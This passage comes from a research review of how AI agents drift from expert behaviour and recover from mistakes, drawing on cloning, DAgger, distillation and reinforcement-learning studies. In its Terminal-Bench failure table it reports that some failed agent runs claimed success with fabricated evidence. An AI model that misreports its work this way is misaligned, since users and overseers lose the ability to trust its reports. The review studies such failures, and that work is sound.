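Adding the corrections after pretraining worked much less well. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on solutions with a 20% false-start rate. They first used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Accuracy on the hardest problems in one version of the test was 78% before fine-tuning and between 63% and 79% after, depending on the settings. Updating all the weights raised it to 88% but took as much training text as the original pretraining.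 Including the same kind of corrections from the start of pretraining gave 92%.

The models trained only on correct solutions still encoded information about their mistakes. A simple classifier that read their internal activations could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. But using the classifier to erase bad steps and let the model try again raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Detecting a mistake and finding the right alternative are evidently separate skills, so an agent may detect that an edit has gone wrong and still be unable to find a good next step.

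These results support the idea that pretraining data can teach recovery, and suggest that light fine-tuning on a few thousand clean demonstrations won't. The models learned from synthetic problems, so the results don't show that ordinary pretraining teaches recovery. Part of the gain may also come from a lower ε rather than from recovery. Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from fake mistakes, made by inserting a later step of the solution too early. Some of those steps were ready to compute, so the training may have taught the models not to skip ahead.

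The closest evidence from models trained on real text is in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025), which tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, saved at different stages of pretraining. Each checkpoint received a question and a chain of reasoning with a deliberate error, followed by the word "Wait". Accuracy rose with pretraining on all six sets of questions, and its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76. When the faulty reasoning was the model's own, the average correlation was only 0.36. In 86 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set, the model never corrected itself.

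The tests with self-made errors were harder by design, since they used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly. The result for inserted errors doesn't isolate recovery, because Essential AI counts every correct answer as a recovery, and a model that simply got better at mathematics would also answer more of these questions correctly. Isolating recovery requires comparing each model's accuracy with and without the inserted error.

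Later training on corrections may add little even to a broadly pretrained model. *First Try Matters* (2025) fine-tuned two such models on solutions to 6,000 mathematics problems. Solutions that corrected a wrong answer helped no more than solutions that only rechecked a right one. Corrective data may be more useful to agents, because they can observe the effects of their mistakes in their environment.

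Agents also make mistakes unlike those described in most text. A forum post may explain an error message, but editing the wrong file often produces no message. Few people publish a full record of 40 commands in which they made a mistake at the eighth and nobody noticed it until the thirtieth. Text is even less helpful for handling a wrong click in a graphical program, and specialist computer-use agents often recover badly despite their pretraining.

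### Coverage of responses and coverage of states

In recent theory, the word coverage has a narrower meaning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model π̂ as

Cov_N = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

Here x is a prompt, and y is a complete response drawn from the data distribution π. The coverage profile is the share of these responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so a low value is good. In *Best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N responses and a scorer picks the best. Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed.

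They also proved that training with log loss can achieve good coverage at a rate that does not depend on response length, provided some model in the class matches the data distribution. This guarantee does not extend to KL divergence. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence of trained models grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

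This usefully explains why a pretrained model is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but it does not address off-track states. The responses in the definition, and all the partial responses leading to them, come from the data. The profile therefore does not depend on what the model does after a mistake that never appears in the data.

Janson's three-state example shows how coverage differs from reward on a single run. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner reproduces the expert's whole run with probability 0.9. That run is only 1.1 times as likely under the expert as under the learner, so coverage is already perfect for N = 2, but one run in ten loses nearly all its reward. Taking the better of two runs cuts this to one in a hundred. That requires a way to tell which run is better, and each run must start fresh, which an agent can't do after deleting a user's files.

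In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) say that a policy has demonstrator action coverage γ if, in every state, its probability of taking each action is at least γ times the demonstrator's. The smaller γ is, the more attempts the policy may need before it tries an action the demonstrator would take.

Ordinary behavior cloning can fail this test where data are thin. Suppose a state with four possible actions appears once in the demonstrations. A policy that copies the observed frequencies rules out the three unrecorded actions, even if the demonstrator often uses them. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a case in which, with fewer than 50 demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that the cloned policy rules out actions needed to get within 0.001 of the demonstrator's reward.

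Their remedy is to train the policy on the range of demonstrator behavior still plausible given the data. In the example, if all behaviors are equally plausible beforehand, averaging over that range gives the recorded action a 40% probability and each other action 20%. As demonstrations accumulate, the policy approaches the ordinary clone. On robot tasks, this made later reinforcement learning more effective without worsening the policy's initial performance.

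In that work, "pretraining" means cloning a large set of demonstrations, without web text. A wider spread of actions helps a learner discover what works when it can practice and observe rewards. A deployed agent can't learn which action is right from that spread alone, so it still needs to know how to recover.

### What fine-tuning can erase

Even if a pretrained model can handle off-track states, that ability has to survive fine-tuning on demonstrations that contain none of them. *Actions as Language* (2025) warns that full fine-tuning on robot demonstrations can overwrite general knowledge from pretraining. It proposes expressing robot actions in language, so that the data resemble what the model already predicts. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, also write actions as text,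 keep a frozen copy of the vision network beside a trainable one, and mix robot demonstrations with other vision-language data. Their policies coped better with disturbed images, new instructions and new environments.

Fine-tuning has to preserve what the model may need when a task goes wrong, but freezing the pretrained weights can keep the model from learning the task well. In VirtualHome, a policy with a frozen GPT-2 succeeded on only 17% of new combinations, compared with 58% after full fine-tuning and 47% when trained from random weights. When Zhang and colleagues froze the vision network of the Qwen2.5-VL policy, the average number of Calvin tasks completed in a row fell from 4.1 to 2.8.

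A policy's average success rate doesn't reliably show whether that has happened. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) let robot policies attempt each starting position many times. As training went on, the average success rate per attempt kept improving or leveled off, while the share of positions the policy solved at least once began to fall.

Suppose the policy succeeds 80% of the time from half the positions and 20% of the time from the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, and it almost always solves a position within 32 attempts. If more training changes these rates to 100% and 2%, the average rises to 51%, but the share of positions solved within 32 attempts falls to 74%.

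Sun and colleagues trace the decline to overfitting. In later training, error on held-out demonstrations rose most for observations with few close neighbors in the training data. States that a policy reaches through its own mistakes are likely to have few close neighbors too. Their single-task policies started from random weights, so the decline was not a loss of pretrained knowledge. Still, the result is a reason to expect that long fine-tuning on a narrow set of transcripts will do the most damage in off-track states, where a score on held-out expert transcripts won't reveal it.

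### The missing experiment

VirtualHome would be a good environment for training two copies of GPT-2 on the same demonstrations, one from pretrained weights and one from random weights, and then measuring each copy's errors in the states it reaches by itself. The planner has the conditions and effects of every action, so it should be able to find the best continuation even after the agent has made mistakes. Each action's error is then the number of extra steps it makes necessary, so harmless differences from the expert are not counted as errors.

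The two networks will probably differ in ε when trained on the same demonstrations. The experiment therefore needs a second comparison, in which the weaker network gets more demonstrations until both networks disagree with the planner equally often in the states the planner visits. If the pretrained network still loses less per mistake, the off-track claim is right. At ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, only about one run in ten contains a mistake, so 5,000 runs per network would yield roughly 480 runs with mistakes.

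The networks will also make different mistakes and reach different states, so one may seem to recover better only because its mistakes are easier to fix. Starting each network from the states the other reached would distinguish better recovery from easier mistakes. Repeating the test with scrambled vocabulary, and with a pretraining corpus stripped of corrections, would show whether any advantage comes from what the network learned about mistakes during pretraining.

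Comparing a pretrained network with a randomly initialized one is impractical for a large coding agent, because the random one would have to learn English and programming from the demonstrations alone. Researchers could instead fine-tune a series of public OLMo-2 pretraining checkpoints on the same demonstrations and plot each one's error rate in off-track states against its error rate in the expert's states. Both rates will probably fall as pretraining continues. The claim that pretraining gives extra help in off-track states requires later checkpoints to make fewer errors there than earlier checkpoints with the same error rate in the expert's states.

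## Drift from the expert's states and the value of on-policy data

*On-policy data*, meaning training examples gathered in states the learner itself reaches, should help little if pretraining already prepares an agent for the states its own mistakes lead to, and a lot if it doesn't. Results from experiments with coding agents fall somewhere between these predictions. They also raise the possibility that agents recover well because of reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, since many current agents have had reinforcement learning, which always trains an agent in its own states.

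### Measuring drift turn by turn

In the most direct study of coding agents fine-tuned on demonstrations, *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far two such agents drift from the expert they learned to copy. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the agents were 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned on about 5,000 of the expert's runs. The researchers picked ten software-repair problems at random and generated 50 runs with each model.

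To compare the agents' histories, they used an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (here 4,096) so that similar texts get similar lists. They embedded the history after every turn. For each turn they then took groups of ten runs, fitted a normal distribution to each group's embeddings, and computed the *Fréchet distance* d between the student's groups and the expert's:

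d² = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average embeddings of the two groups. C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the embeddings spread around those averages, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the two fitted distributions are the same.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Lauffer notes in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the distance between different groups of expert runs stayed close to zero, so the natural spread of runs as they get longer does not explain the rise. The individual values are rough because ten runs are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with more than eight million distinct entries.

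The cloned agents therefore do undergo covariate shift, but a greater distance between embeddings does not necessarily mean more errors. An agent that reads the files in a different order has a different history for the rest of the run, even if it fixes the bug. The two students' distances from the expert grew almost identically, yet the larger student solves 36.4% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug reports from real projects, while the smaller one solves 15.2%. The later turns may also be unrepresentative, because finished runs drop out and the student may be stuck in many of those that remain.

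Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a measure closer to error. They let a 4-billion-parameter student act on 100 tasks and compared its next-token probabilities with those of its 30-billion-parameter teacher, given the same history. The average reverse KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in cloning, then rose to about 0.126 as cloning continued. When they trained the student with a version of DAgger instead, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

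Prolonged cloning made the student less like its teacher in the states the student reaches. Li and colleagues attribute this rebound in divergence to covariate shift. Confirming that would require also measuring the divergence over training in the teacher's own states, since ordinary overfitting could raise it there too.

### Letting the expert finish the student's run

DAgger's step-by-step queries to the expert have two drawbacks for language-model agents. The project's tests can't check a single corrected action, and the expert must reprocess a long history for each query. Lauffer and colleagues designed *on-policy expert corrections* to avoid both problems.

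The student starts a task and works for a random number of turns, up to 30. The expert then takes over and finishes the task. It receives the student's history, reformatted for the expert, with no indication that another model produced it. Lauffer and colleagues keep the run only if the code passes all the tests. They also discard runs that contain the same command three times in a row or a very long series of file reads. They train the student only on the expert's turns, using the student's turns as context.

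In one run, the task was to fix a bug in YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files, that kept it from skipping files on a user's ignore list. The student spent most of 29 turns rereading the same few source files, 50 lines at a time. The expert then took over and kept reading for two commands before finding that the code accepted only a single piece of text where the user had supplied a list. It reproduced the error and fixed it. A run by the expert alone probably wouldn't contain those 29 turns, so it couldn't show the student what to do after them.

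The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the 32-billion-parameter student solved. The student had learned from 2,000 expert runs before this experiment.

| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

An agent trained on a mixture of about 1,900 runs did better than one trained on 3,000 expert runs, and it solved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 expert runs. Assuming the two agents' results are independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 percentage points, so part of the gain could be luck.

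If drift is the problem, later corrections should help the student more, because it has had more time to leave the expert's states. Lauffer and colleagues compared three sets of 372 corrections, each mixed with 372 expert runs. The student solved 31% of tasks after training on the set in which the expert took over by turn 6, 32.4% with takeovers at turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% with takeovers at turns 16 to 30. The results rise as predicted, but the first and last differ by only eight tasks. The three sets may also differ in difficulty, because the expert can take over late only on tasks the student has not yet finished.

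Selecting the data carefully mattered about as much as the corrections. Without the filter for repetitive runs, which removed less than 4% of the data, success fell from 40.0% to 36.4%, roughly what expert runs alone achieved. When the loss also included the student's own turns, success was 31.8%. Training entirely on the student's own successful runs made this student worse. Data from the learner's states evidently helps only if it shows good actions in those states.

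To classify the remaining failures, Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and name one cause. Among failures in which the agent never submitted a patch, loops accounted for 58% with the original student, 50% after further cloning and 54% with the best mixture of corrections and expert runs. That is about 28 looping runs after further cloning and 29 with the best mixture, so the corrections didn't make loops rarer. The filter may be part of the reason, since it discards runs with long loops, including any in which the expert then broke out. A drop in faulty patches accounts for about 18 of the 20 additional tasks solved.

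### How far cloning gets without corrections

The student does drift from the expert's states, and correcting this seems to help, but plain cloning still works well. In the kart-racing experiment, more laps by the human driver brought no improvement, whereas here another 3,000 expert runs raised the student's success rate by almost five percentage points.

Li and colleagues tested a version of DAgger in which a random draw before each turn decides whether the student or the teacher acts. The student's share of the turns grows during training, and the teacher supplies its own action for every state, even when the student is acting. They also tested a variant, close to on-policy expert corrections, in which the student starts and the teacher finishes. The table shows results on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks they could run.

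| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger did best at both sizes, which supports Lauffer and colleagues' finding. But cloning alone achieved more than 70% of DAgger's improvement over the starting model.

Drift may do so little damage because much of it consists of harmless differences in approach. Pretraining may also have taught the student how to act in unfamiliar states, and the demonstrations may contain more recovery than the theory assumes. After taking over the YamlLint task, for example, the expert wrote a test script that gave misleading results and revised it repeatedly before it worked. Successful runs on hard tasks often include mistakes and repairs, so a student that copies these runs gets some practice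 at recovery, which it would not get by copying a driver who never leaves the middle of the track.

These experiments can't separate the reasons, because every student was pretrained. Like METR's data, they don't test the quadratic bound either.

### Corrections in other domains

Drift also affects agents outside software repair. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on successful web-browsing runs by stronger models. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper identified training only on the expert's states as a central cause of failure.

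Zhang and colleagues measured recovery more directly, on a hardware design task. Their agent writes a testbench, a program that exercises a chip design in simulation. The simulator reports how much of the design the testbench covered, and the agent then has three chances to rewrite the testbench. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained in three stages. It first learned from the teacher's own drafts and revisions. In the second stage, the student wrote the drafts and the teacher revised mainly the worst of them. In the third, the student revised its own drafts. At each stage, Zhang and colleagues kept the revisions that improved coverage most.

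Their published pass rates make it possible to calculate how many initial failures the agent repaired. The last column gives the net share.

| Training so far | First draft passes | Passes after three revisions | Initial failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.7% | 28.4% | 17% |
| Teacher's drafts and revisions | 45.5% | 60.2% | 27% |
| Teacher's revisions of student drafts | 48.7% | 67.0% | 36% |
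| Student's revisions of its own drafts | 48.2% | 69.2% | 41% |

The last two stages barely improved the first draft, but they clearly improved recovery from a bad one. In the two-state model, that corresponds to a higher recovery rate r with almost the same error rate ε. Zhang and colleagues also compared the first two kinds of data, using equal numbers of examples and simulator calls, and found that training on revisions of the student's drafts helped more than training on revisions of the teacher's. But recovery is unusually simple in this task because the agent rewrites the whole file each time and receives only the latest draft and simulator report, so older mistakes disappear from its context.

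Another approach is to insert failures into recorded runs. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) added timeouts, malformed results and other tool failures, then had GPT-5 write the recoveries, producing more than 50,000 training examples. During use, their agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the listed remedy. Built on Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), the agent recovered from 90% of failures, compared with 33% for the same model trained only on successful runs.

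Much of this gain comes from the lookup. Without it, the recovery rate was 61% for Gemma and 49% for Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), and Llama's rate was the same as after training on successful runs. The inserted failures also differ from an agent's own mistakes, because a tool can time out when the agent has done nothing wrong, and the agent usually gets an error message.

### Learning from mistakes without following them

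Better performance after training on the student's own behavior doesn't always mean better recovery. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, sample four actions from the student in each state of the expert's transcript. From these they take the most probable action a⁻ that differs from the expert's action a⁺, and they train the student to prefer a⁺. Apart from a scaling factor for long actions, the loss is

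−log σ(β·[log(π(a⁺)/π(a⁻)) − log(π₀(a⁺)/π₀(a⁻))])

where π is the student's probability for an action, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy made after initial cloning, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student comes to favor the expert's action more strongly than the frozen copy does.

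On τ-bench retail, where an agent uses a shop's tools to serve simulated customers, this method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 21.7% with cloning to 41.4%. The method never executes the wrong action. Some training examples insert an earlier mistake and its correction into the history, but Chen and Yuille acknowledge that the method can't discover the new states the student would reach by itself. The result suggests that much of the benefit of using a student's own mistakes can come from learning to avoid them in ordinary states, which lowers ε.

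*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) collects data one step off the expert's path. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, it takes about 14,500 states from expert runs and has the agent try three other actions in each. The agent then learns to predict what the environment returns after each action. Separately, it learns to explain why the expert's action was better than its own alternatives. This can teach an agent what a wrong action leads to, but not how to complete the task after taking one.

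### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student carries out the whole run, and the teacher scores every token the student writes. The student learns to minimize the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. Lauffer explains that the student learns from the teacher's judgment of the student's actions, whereas on-policy expert corrections train it on the expert's actions. Distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide.

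On-policy distillation trains the student on states that its own actions lead to, which should remove covariate shift. In the coding experiments by Li and colleagues, however, it did only slightly better than cloning with the smaller student (23.4% against 22.9%) and 2.8 percentage points better with the larger one. One reason is that a weak student's early runs mostly fail, so most of the teacher's feedback is on actions taken in states from which the student is very unlikely to succeed.

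Another reason is that the teacher may also be unreliable in the states the student reaches. *TCOD* (2026) finds that in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the divergence between student and teacher grows with each turn as errors accumulate. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that a student's early errors can lead to histories in which the teacher's predictions are less reliable. The expert in the classical theory gives the right action in every state, but a teacher model doesn't always. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) therefore has the teacher take some of the turns to bring the run back to states familiar to the teacher.

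*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) traced failed runs back to an early, pivotal mistake. Guiding the agent for only a few turns after the mistake was often enough for the run to succeed, so many of these mistakes were recoverable. Standard on-policy distillation eliminated most runs that stopped before the task was complete, but the pivotal mistakes persisted. The paper argues that the student rarely tries the recovery by itself, so the teacher has little to reward. It therefore adds examples of the recovery actions for the student to learn from.

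### Why imitating corrections can fall short

A student model's mistakes change as it learns, so corrections of its old mistakes may not fit the new ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems and then giving it a chance to revise its answers. Revision lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the model was fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with right ones, its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second.

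Most of that improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 3.6%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%. Kumar and colleagues also found covariate shift over just two turns: during training, the model got better at fixing wrong answers written by the original model but much worse at fixing the ones it now wrote itself.

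To address this, they trained both attempts by reinforcement learning. They first rewarded good second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to the original model's. They then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for improving between them. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points from the first attempt to the second, while the trained model's rose by about 4.4. The model had no outside feedback in these tests, whereas a coding agent can run its code and read the error, so imitating corrections may work better for agents.

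### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, runs the agent several times on each task and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. When an agent makes a mistake, recovers and succeeds, GRPO can reinforce the recovery, even though no expert demonstrated it.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, came close to isolating this effect. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and compared it with the starting model in identical states. One task was FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle for which they could calculate the exact value of every move. The other was a multi-turn programming task, where they scored each version of the code by the tests it passed. They then inserted a wrong action and compared the two models'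 next steps and how often each went on to succeed.

| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acts better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an inserted error where it acts better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an inserted error, starting model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an inserted error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the agent clearly better at recovering from mistakes, but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, at ordinary steps. Recovery takes extra turns, so the advantage depended on having enough of them. With the full budget of 70 turns in FrozenLake, the trained model solved 72.4% of puzzles in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 61.6% for the starting model. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did slightly worse than the starting model (28.7% against 30.3%).

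Zhu and colleagues did not include a cloned agent, so their experiment doesn't show whether cloning would also have improved recovery. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared cloning and GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same 200 problems, which required searching a small set of documents. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the starting model solved 77 of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 81 after GRPO and 73 after cloning.

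Nine of those problems were solvable only after GRPO and one only after cloning. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But the result is weak evidence about recovery. With one or a few attempts per problem, GRPO and the starting model were nearly tied, and Zhai and colleagues found that GRPO mainly improved how the agent used the information it retrieved.

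In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning beat cloning on the same tool-use data in 11 of 12 comparisons. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, cloning lowered the scores of three of the four models by 5 to 14 percentage points. The pretrained models evidently had some ability to handle multi-turn tasks, and cloning damaged it. Chen and Yuille measured 40.0% for GRPO and 21.7% for cloning on τ-bench.

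Li and colleagues found the opposite on coding tasks. GRPO raised their smaller student's success rate only from 11.2% to 11.6%, while cloning doubled it. The comparison isn't matched, because they trained GRPO on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty and the cloned agent on 2,338. It still illustrates a limit of reinforcement learning. If every run in a group fails, none scores above the average, so there is nothing to reinforce.

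### Why pretraining is hard to credit

Developers often combine all these kinds of training. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) clones a 70-billion-parameter teacher and then applies GRPO. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model for command-line work, goes through pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning on more than 290 billion tokens, and finally reinforcement learning. Any of these stages could explain why such an agent recovers smoothly from a bad edit.

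Zhu and colleagues' results make this problem especially serious. They started from a fixed pretrained model and found that reinforcement learning improved its actions after a mistake but not in ordinary states, which is nearly the pattern one would expect if pretraining helped an agent that was off track. Comparisons between older and newer agents, or between small and large ones, therefore can't show that pretraining improves recovery unless the agents had the same reinforcement learning.

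Pretraining may still supply the recoveries that reinforcement learning makes more frequent. Zhu and colleagues found that the starting model's log loss on the trained agent's individual actions averaged 12.2, not far above the 10.3 on its own actions. Training had mostly made actions the model could already take more reliable over a long run. In that case, both stages are necessary.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) uses controlled experiments in an artificial environment to vary the training stages separately. Models pretrained only on individual skills struggled to combine them into long plans, and adding a small amount of long-horizon data to pretraining helped. This long-horizon data shares some content with demonstrations, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

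Excluding agents that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning doesn't fully solve the problem. Lauffer and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which already had training beyond pretraining. And if a teacher learned to recover from errors through reinforcement learning, its transcripts contain those recoveries, so a student can learn them by cloning alone.

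## Recovering from mistakes that are visible in the context

A language-model agent's weights stay fixed during a run, so it can recover from a mistake only by using the text in its context, which includes its own history. Suppose a coding agent edits the wrong file and a test then fails. The model predicts its next command from text that now includes both the edit and the failure message. The message may change rereading the file from an unlikely command to a likely one.

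A policy that sees only the current state has no such record. If the policy is deterministic, a robot arm that pushes against a jammed drawer will push forever, because pushing changes nothing it can see. Its recovery rate r in the two-state model is zero. A coding agent without a history could open the file it had damaged, but it wouldn't know which lines it had changed. With a history, the agent's input changes at every turn even if the environment doesn't. This makes a new action possible but not certain, and cloned coding agents still get stuck in loops.

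Recovery takes four steps. A sign of the mistake has to appear, and the agent has to notice it, find the cause, and act while repair is still possible. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, the agent recovers from only 41% of its mistakes.

An agent can notice its mistake without an error message. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) injected faults that caused agents to make malformed tool calls. Some agents repaired their calls after noticing that the change they intended had not happened, and others after comparing the call with the tool's specification. Agents recovered from 3% to 26% of malformed calls, depending on the model.

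### Self-correction with and without feedback

Without any outside signal, a model can find a mistake only by rereading its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models of the time struggled to do this on reasoning problems and sometimes got worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash also got worse in the later experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

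Newer models do better, mainly where an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without feedback. On logic puzzles where a model can test its answer against explicit conditions, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, went from 76% to 94% correct. Revision changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong on these puzzles, but up to 13% on harder reasoning and knowledge questions.

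Revision can therefore do harm even when a model is good at fixing mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and separated the two effects:

change in accuracy = (1 − A)·R − A·H

Here A is the accuracy before revision, R is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But because 89% of its initial answers were right, it spoiled 159 answers and repaired 122. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 87%. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on these questions.

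An agent that is on track gets nearly every step right, so revising every step would introduce more errors than it fixes. If 99% of its actions were correct and revision fixed and broke actions at Llama's rates, revising all of them would lower its accuracy to 94%. Outside feedback lets the agent revise only when something probably went wrong. If a failed test means that the last action had a 50% chance of being wrong, revising it at the same rates raises its chance of being right to about 65%. Feedback thus makes revision worthwhile even for a model that is no better at repairing mistakes, and it usually also contains clues about the cause.

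### How terminal agents lose a run

Coding agents get plenty of feedback but often fail to use it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by agents that type commands into a terminal. The runs covered 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests only the final state of the computer. Seven models attempted the tasks, including general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and coding models such as Qwen3 Coder and Devstral 2. They ran in three *scaffolds*, the programs that pass a model's commands to the terminal and return the output. Zhao and colleagues used the models as released, without tuning them on demonstrations, so earlier reinforcement learning may account for some of their recoveries.

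The agents succeeded in 610 runs and failed in 1,184. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two people checked and corrected them. The labels marked the decisive error, the point where the run was lost (after which the two people saw no successful recovery), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7, the loss at step 12 and the first visible sign at step 16.

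Across individual runs, agents had a median of one step to recover, although subtracting these medians suggests five. The decisive error left agents no steps in 39% of failed runs and more than ten in 20%.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose changes the program Git tracks. At step 2 it issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing. A successful change of directory prints nothing either, so GPT-5 assumed it was in the right place, when in fact it was still in the folder where it had started. (If the search finds no repository, the command as written amounts to moving into the current folder, which succeeds silently.)

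Zhao and colleagues consider the run lost at step 6, where GPT-5 settled on the wrong folder. It then wrote every page of the site there without getting an error message. The first error came at step 23, when it tried to record the finished pages and Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

This recovery failed at the first stage, noticing the error, because no sign of it appeared for 21 steps. The agent could have produced a sign by printing the name of the current folder at step 3. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable when they saw no recovery from it, so the label "lost" does not establish that recovery was impossible. An agent that located the repository at step 23 might still have moved the pages into it. The short median window therefore reflects both the agents' behavior and the difficulty of undoing the damage.

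In another run the signal appeared at once, but the agent misread it. Gemini tried to create a shared folder using sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error message because sudo wasn't installed. Its next command created the folder without sudo and then, only if that worked, called sudo to add a group of users. The same error came back, which implied that the folder now existed, but Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and eventually created it somewhere else.

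Misjudgments like these were more common than a lack of skill. In 58% of failed runs, the agent made the decisive error even though it had access to the information needed to avoid the mistake. Missing knowledge or ability explained 33%, and obstacles in the environment explained most of the rest.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

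That gap may overstate the difference in alertness between successful and failed runs, because Zhao and colleagues count only responses made before recovery became impossible. The agent has the whole run to respond in a successful run, but in half of the failed runs recovery was impossible by step 12.

The table shows what agents mostly did once a run was lost, and how much of the remaining work each behavior took up.

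| Main behavior after the run was lost | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that noticed something was wrong but repaired the wrong problem wasted more steps than any other group. Trying for longer would not have helped them without a better diagnosis.

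An observer not committed to the original plan also had trouble spotting the errors. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial transcripts and judge whether each run was already lost. When it judged a run lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it identified only 29% of the lost runs, even when given the task's requirements.

### What successful runs leave out

The 71% covers only successful runs, which by definition exclude runs where the agent failed to recover from a decisive error, so it isn't the chance that an agent recovers from an error. About 433 successful runs contained an error that the agent overcame, and all 1,184 failed runs contained one that it didn't. So only 27% of the 1,617 runs with errors succeeded.

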